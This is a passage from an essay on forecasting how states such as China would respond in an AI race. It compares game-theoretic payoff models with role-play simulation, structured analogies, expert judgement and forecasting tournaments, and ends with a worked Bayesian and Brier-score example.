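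Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in 2022 that the United States had twice raced against an opponent that was hardly racing. Germany had given up any serious attempt to build an atomic bomb by the time the Manhattan Project was fully under way, and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead, did not exist. In both cases, though, secrecy and real hostility could have caused the mistake even if nobody had described the situation as a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American talk of a race to superintelligence went beyond the evidence that China was in one.

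Critics of this argument can reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. The United States restricts China's access to chips, China restricts exports of minerals, and both countries' armed forces want AI. If racing is each country's dominant strategy, changing the vocabulary won't change what either country does. Race talk may also be an effect of the rivalry rather than a cause, since leaders who already intend to race have good reason to tell voters that they are in one. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", but Trump would probably have opposed it even if nobody had described AI development as a race.

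The reply works against the claim that rhetoric created the rivalry between the two countries, but less well against the narrower claim that rhetoric can turn a rivalry over chips, exports and military power into a race to AGI. If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, Washington's insistence that AGI decides everything could give it a reason to shift toward AGI. Nobody has good evidence that this has happened. Researchers could look for it by comparing American statements with later Chinese plans and spending on AGI, while accounting for technical progress that could have changed minds in both governments.

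Chinese reactions to the pacing proposal suggest that softer language has limited effect when policy stays restrictive. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China on safety, but in November Amodei said it also involves "holding the line on export controls". *Global Times* called the September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. The newspaper's reading is hostile, but the rivalry it describes has a basis in Amodei's own statement that pacing should not sacrifice the American lead.

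## Rational-actor forecasts against other methods

A rival's interests are hard to establish, so a forecaster might do better with a method that doesn't start from them. The most direct test of this idea is Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), which compared game theorists' forecasts with those of students, some of whom acted out the conflicts. Green also questioned the 90 percent accuracy claimed for Bueno de Mesquita's model.

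### Acting out a conflict

Green used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a steel company's argument over buying new plants. Forecasters read a short description of a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. In one case, American football players and team owners disagreed over how to share revenue. The options were a long strike, a medium one, a short one affecting only preseason games, or no strike. The players struck for most of the regular season.

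Some of the students simply read the description and chose, a method forecasting researchers call unaided judgement. Green e-mailed 558 game theorists, and the 21 who sent forecasts worked from the same material. They typically had about six years' experience with game theory, and they spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

The other students role-played the situations, a method Green later called simulated interaction. Each student read about one role and then about the situation before meeting the others in character. In the nurses' dispute, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They usually bargained for up to an hour, and the group's decision became the forecast.

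| Percent of forecasts correct | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six conflicts | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |
| Panalba alone | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| The other five | 28 | 27 | 28 | 61 |

The abstract of the 2002 paper gives only the six-conflict averages, which suggest that game theorists forecast somewhat better than untrained students. Nearly all of that advantage comes from Panalba, a case in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its drugs. Nobody represented the consumers, so the board had no rival to bargain with. J. Scott Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left the case out for that reason, and the game theorists then did no better than guessing. (He is not the Armstrong who modelled races between AI teams.)

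Both summaries are accurate, but the five remaining conflicts are a better guide to how rivals respond to each other. Panalba suggests that assuming self-interest can work well when a company decides alone, though it is only one case.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) also dropped Panalba and added three new conflicts, which the table combines with the earlier five.

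| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players and owners divide revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker seeks to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Phone company bids for a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company considers new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
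| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), an earlier version, puts unaided judgement at 32 percent, which does not change the comparison. Most people would not have predicted the result of that comparison. Before hearing it, 77 academics, students and professionals gave median estimates of 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for simulated interaction.

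More experience with game theory didn't improve accuracy. Game theorists with under five years of experience were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with more. Counting near misses improved the game theorists' results only slightly. In the football dispute, for example, 88 percent of them expected a strike, but they split evenly over its length. Green asked five people to rate how useful each possible forecast would have been, from 0 to 10. Forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6, while those from game theorists averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 expected from guessing.

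Each simulated forecast came from several people and each game theorist's from one, but pooling the game theorists' forecasts didn't close the gap in accuracy. Their most popular choice was right in three of the eight conflicts, or 38 percent, well below the 62 percent for a single simulation. The most popular outcome of the simulations was right in seven of the eight. The exception was the Dutch artists' conflict, where most groups made the same mistake, so more groups would probably not have helped.

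The conflict most like the AI race is the 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq over the Euphrates. Syria had begun filling a reservoir behind a new dam, which cut the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. Iraq could have gone to war or bombed the dam, but Syria agreed to release more water. Six of eight game theorists and nine of ten simulations forecast this outcome. Both methods did well, but one dispute is very little evidence about rivalry between states.

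### Objections and replies

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers chose them. Erev, Roth and colleagues point out that one well-chosen example can prove that a theory sometimes fails. Such examples are less suited to measuring a theory's average accuracy, because whoever picks them may favour cases it handles badly. In a comment on the 2002 study, Erev and Roth's team also suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others.

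Green answered by choosing three new conflicts that resembled those game theorists had tried to forecast, such as disputes over shared resources. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26 percent on the old conflicts to 39 percent on the new ones, but simulated interaction still beat them in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. Simulated interaction made 49 percent fewer errors than the game theorists in the four conflicts they found easiest and 45 percent fewer in the four they found hardest. These results make it less likely that an unlucky choice of conflicts explains the difference, although the eight conflicts were not a random sample.

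A more serious problem is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Green had economics students read the theorists' accounts of their methods and rate, from 0 to 10, how far each had applied game theory. The average was 2.2. Forecasts that scored at least 3 were right 42 percent of the time and the rest 37 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Green acknowledges there is no evidence that the theorists built formal models. The experiments therefore show that asking a game theorist for an opinion adds little, but not that a solved game with carefully estimated payoffs would do as badly. In the study of Procter & Gamble's price changes, such a game predicted competitors' responses better than their past reactions did.

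Some game theorists declined to take part on principle, including one who called game theory "a mediocre predictor of actual behaviour". Others declined because the descriptions left out too much, and one wanted to know more about the parties' preferences and institutions before choosing a model. Green replied that everyone had the same material, which makes the comparison fair to the three methods as he used them. But a government analyst studying Beijing could spend months estimating payoffs, and the test didn't measure how much that would help.

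Hindsight may also have made the task too easy. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended, so they could have left out plausible outcomes that hadn't happened. That would raise every method's accuracy, so it casts more doubt on the 62 percent figure than on the comparison between methods.

Other scholars questioned whether game theory and role-playing were competitors. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability*, a 2016 blog summary, describes Bolton's argument that nobody can design a good role-play without knowing some game theory. It also covers Wright's view that game theory forecasts general market behaviour and laboratory games better than one-off conflicts. Bolton is partly right, because anyone who sets up a role-play must name the players and list their options, which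 are the first steps of a rational-actor forecast. The role-play then replaces the later steps of assigning payoffs and solving the game.

Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that none of the critics' concerns threatened his conclusion. He also said that other uses of game theory may be ill-founded if it can't forecast. That goes too far, since advice to a player with a dominant strategy needs no forecast. He invited advocates of game theory to repeat the research, which would be especially valuable because he and Armstrong ran nearly all the simulations and expected them to work. Armstrong told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the 2002 paper would be accepted if he responded reasonably to reviewers.

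### Analogies and the rival's shoes

In a cheaper method, structured analogies, experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of the possible decisions in the current conflict. The closest matches determine the forecast. For his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) recruited 41 experts on conflict. They were right in 45 percent of 60 forecasts made this way, compared with about a third when they used no formal method.

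For the AI race, an expert might list how the Soviet Union responded when the United States ended its biological weapons programme, and how other AI companies responded when Anthropic called for slower development. These cases suggest opposite forecasts, so the result depends on which the expert judges more similar to the current situation. Writing the list down stops the expert from using only the first case that comes to mind. But a pause in AI development may have no close analogy, and the experiments don't show how well the method works without one.

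Officials are often told to consider the other side's point of view. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested this advice on nine conflicts by asking forecasters to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31 percent of the time, and second-year undergraduates were right 33 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time, and forecasts from simulated interaction were right 60 percent of the time.

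This raises doubts about rational-actor forecasts, because a modeller who writes down Beijing's payoffs is also imagining the race from Beijing's side. The modeller has to be more precise than someone who only imagines it, but the study didn't test whether that precision helps. The study does suggest that a person thinking alone about every party misses something that emerges when people bargain with each other.

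Escalation may partly explain why simulations and outside forecasters produce different predictions. In one classroom auction, the winner received a dollar and the two highest bidders both had to pay their bids. Someone who had bid 99 cents and been outbid at a dollar could offer $1.01 and, if that bid won, lose one cent instead of 99. The other bidder then faced the same choice, and bidding reached $3.10 before the experimenter stopped it. An outsider would probably not predict that people would bid $3.10 for a dollar, but participants in a simulation can escalate in a similar way.

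Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity generator, acted out how their competitors would behave in a new wholesale market, then ignored the results because these differed so much from their own beliefs. One of the company's managers told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, and companies have less reason to talk about simulations that misled them.

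### Expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock, who had suggested that Bueno de Mesquita's model might only be averaging its experts' opinions, tested expert judgement on a much larger scale. Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he concluded that these experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Specialists forecast hardly better than well-read people from other fields.

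Tetlock also found that experts who drew on several theories, whom he called foxes, forecast better than hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. An analyst who explains every Chinese decision by a desire to win the AI race resembles a hedgehog. However, Tetlock's evidence is about how people think, and a fox could still use a game-theoretic model for part of a forecast.

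Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament in which many questions were about what a government would do by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. About an hour of training made volunteers roughly 10 percent more accurate, and working in teams also helped. The top 2 percent, whom the project called superforecasters, stayed accurate in later years, so luck can't explain most of their success.

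The project combined its volunteers' forecasts by averaging them, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moving the average further from 50 percent. Suppose two people start by thinking that China is equally likely to accept or reject a deal. Each then learns an independent fact that raises their estimate of acceptance to 70 percent. Someone who knew both facts would say about 84 percent, so the plain average of 70 is too cautious. If the two people had instead learned the same fact, 70 percent would be right.

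These tournaments are good evidence that people can forecast some government decisions, but weaker evidence that they can forecast how rivals will respond in an AI race. The headline results combine questions about rivals with questions about elections and prices, and most questions resolved within about a year. The tournaments compared forecasters and ways of combining their forecasts, so they don't show whether a payoff model would have helped.

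### Games about the AI race

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams play governments and AI companies. Each turn, they decide what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, summarises 43 games facilitated over four years.

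In the reported games, races destabilised the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams reached agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

The hacking incidents of 2026 fit the game's emphasis on cybersecurity, but this theme can't be scored as a forecast because it came without a date or a probability. The game is meant to help people explore possible futures, and much of what happens in it is too far ahead to check. Its results also depend partly on the rules. If the designers make advanced AI powerful and hard to control, races in the game will tend to end badly whatever the players are like. Because all 43 games share one set of assumptions, they are weaker evidence about real governments than 43 independent observations would be.

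To get a testable forecast, a researcher could follow Green's procedure more closely and simulate one decision with a near deadline. For example, each group could decide how many of the Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong will be admitted to China by 17 February 2027. Players would represent the Chinese ministries, chipmakers and AI developers, and American officials. The organiser would publish the possible decisions before the first group met. If four of ten groups admitted at least 50,000 more chips, the forecast would be a 40 percent chance of that outcome.

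Ten such simulations would be fairly cheap. Green estimated that they cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description. For AI, the description is the weak point because its writer must decide what Chinese officials believe and which of them have influence. Several analysts with different views could each write one, and comparing the resulting forecasts would show how much they depend on the writer. Language models could play the roles even more cheaply, but they can't replace people because their choices in race games vary too much with the model and the prompt.

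### A payoff model as one input

A forecaster can use a rational-actor model alongside these other methods. The game theorist Roger Myerson (1992) suggested that analysing a series of simple models, each showing the effect of one or two factors, may be better than building a single complicated one. The forecaster can treat each simple model as a hypothesis about the rival and give it a weight.

Suppose Washington clears a new chip for sale to China, and a forecaster wants to predict whether Beijing will allow it in. The forecaster puts the probability at 90 percent if Beijing mainly wants computing power and 20 percent if it mainly wants self-reliance. If the two motives seem equally likely, the forecast should be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55 percent.

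Beijing then refuses the chip. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of a refusal under that hypothesis, which was 10 percent for computing power and 80 percent for self-reliance. The products are 0.05 and 0.40, and dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives new weights of about 11 percent for computing power and 89 percent for self-reliance. If Washington later clears a similar chip, the forecast probability that Beijing will admit it is 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 20, or about 28 percent.

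The Brier score measures each forecast's error. Because Beijing refused, the outcome counts as 0, and the score is the square of the probability the forecaster gave to admission.

| Forecast | Probability of admission | Brier score after refusal | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing wants computing power | 90% | 0.81 | 11% |
| Beijing wants self-reliance | 20% | 0.04 | 89% |
| Equal mixture | 55% | 0.30 | |

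The mixture scored much better than the computing-power hypothesis and slightly worse than always forecasting 50 percent, which scores 0.25. It also beat the two hypotheses' average score of about 0.43. This is a general property of the Brier score, which squares errors and so penalises large ones more than proportionately. If Beijing had admitted the chip, the mixture would have scored 0.20, and the two hypotheses would have averaged about 0.33. Someone who can't tell which hypothesis is right therefore does better, on average, by mixing them than by picking one at random.

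The updated forecast is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. If Beijing admitted the second chip, the 28 percent forecast would score 0.52, and the forecaster would regret moving so far after one refusal. Both hypotheses may be wrong, because Beijing might respond mostly to whatever else is happening in its negotiations with Washington. When the payoffs are guesses, it is sensible to add a third hypothesis that always gives 50 percent. If all three hypotheses start with equal weights, the forecast after the first refusal is 36 percent instead of 28.

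Some events are also more informative than others. If the two hypotheses had implied probabilities of 60 and 50 percent, a refusal would have moved their weights only to 44 and 56 percent. To learn what Beijing is after, a forecaster should therefore look for decisions on which the hypotheses disagree sharply. The forecaster can also make progress on the slowdown question before the United States slows down by updating the weights on decisions that Beijing makes now, although these may be weak evidence of how it would respond to something so unusual.

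The forecaster can then include other methods in the average. Suppose the updated payoff model gives a 28 percent chance that Beijing admits the chip, Beijing admits it in 40 percent of simulations, and Beijing has admitted 20 percent of similar products in the past. The plain average is about 29 percent. The forecaster shouldn't move this average further from 50 percent, the way the Good Judgment Project did with its own, because all three inputs probably reflect the same earlier refusals.

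Simulations can be useful even when they put the actual outcome below 50 percent. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal. Unaided judgement gave a 12 percent chance that the contract would be cancelled, and simulations gave 42 percent. The parties did cancel it, and someone who took the 42 percent seriously would have prepared for that. Both methods would count as wrong in a tally of correct forecasts, but simulations had a Brier score of 0.34 against 0.77 for unaided judgement, where lower is better.

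A forecaster can test whether the payoff model improves forecasts by recording two probabilities for each question before the event, one using all the methods and one leaving out the payoff model. If the forecasts made without the model score just as well on average after about fifty varied questions, the forecaster can stop using it for questions of that kind.
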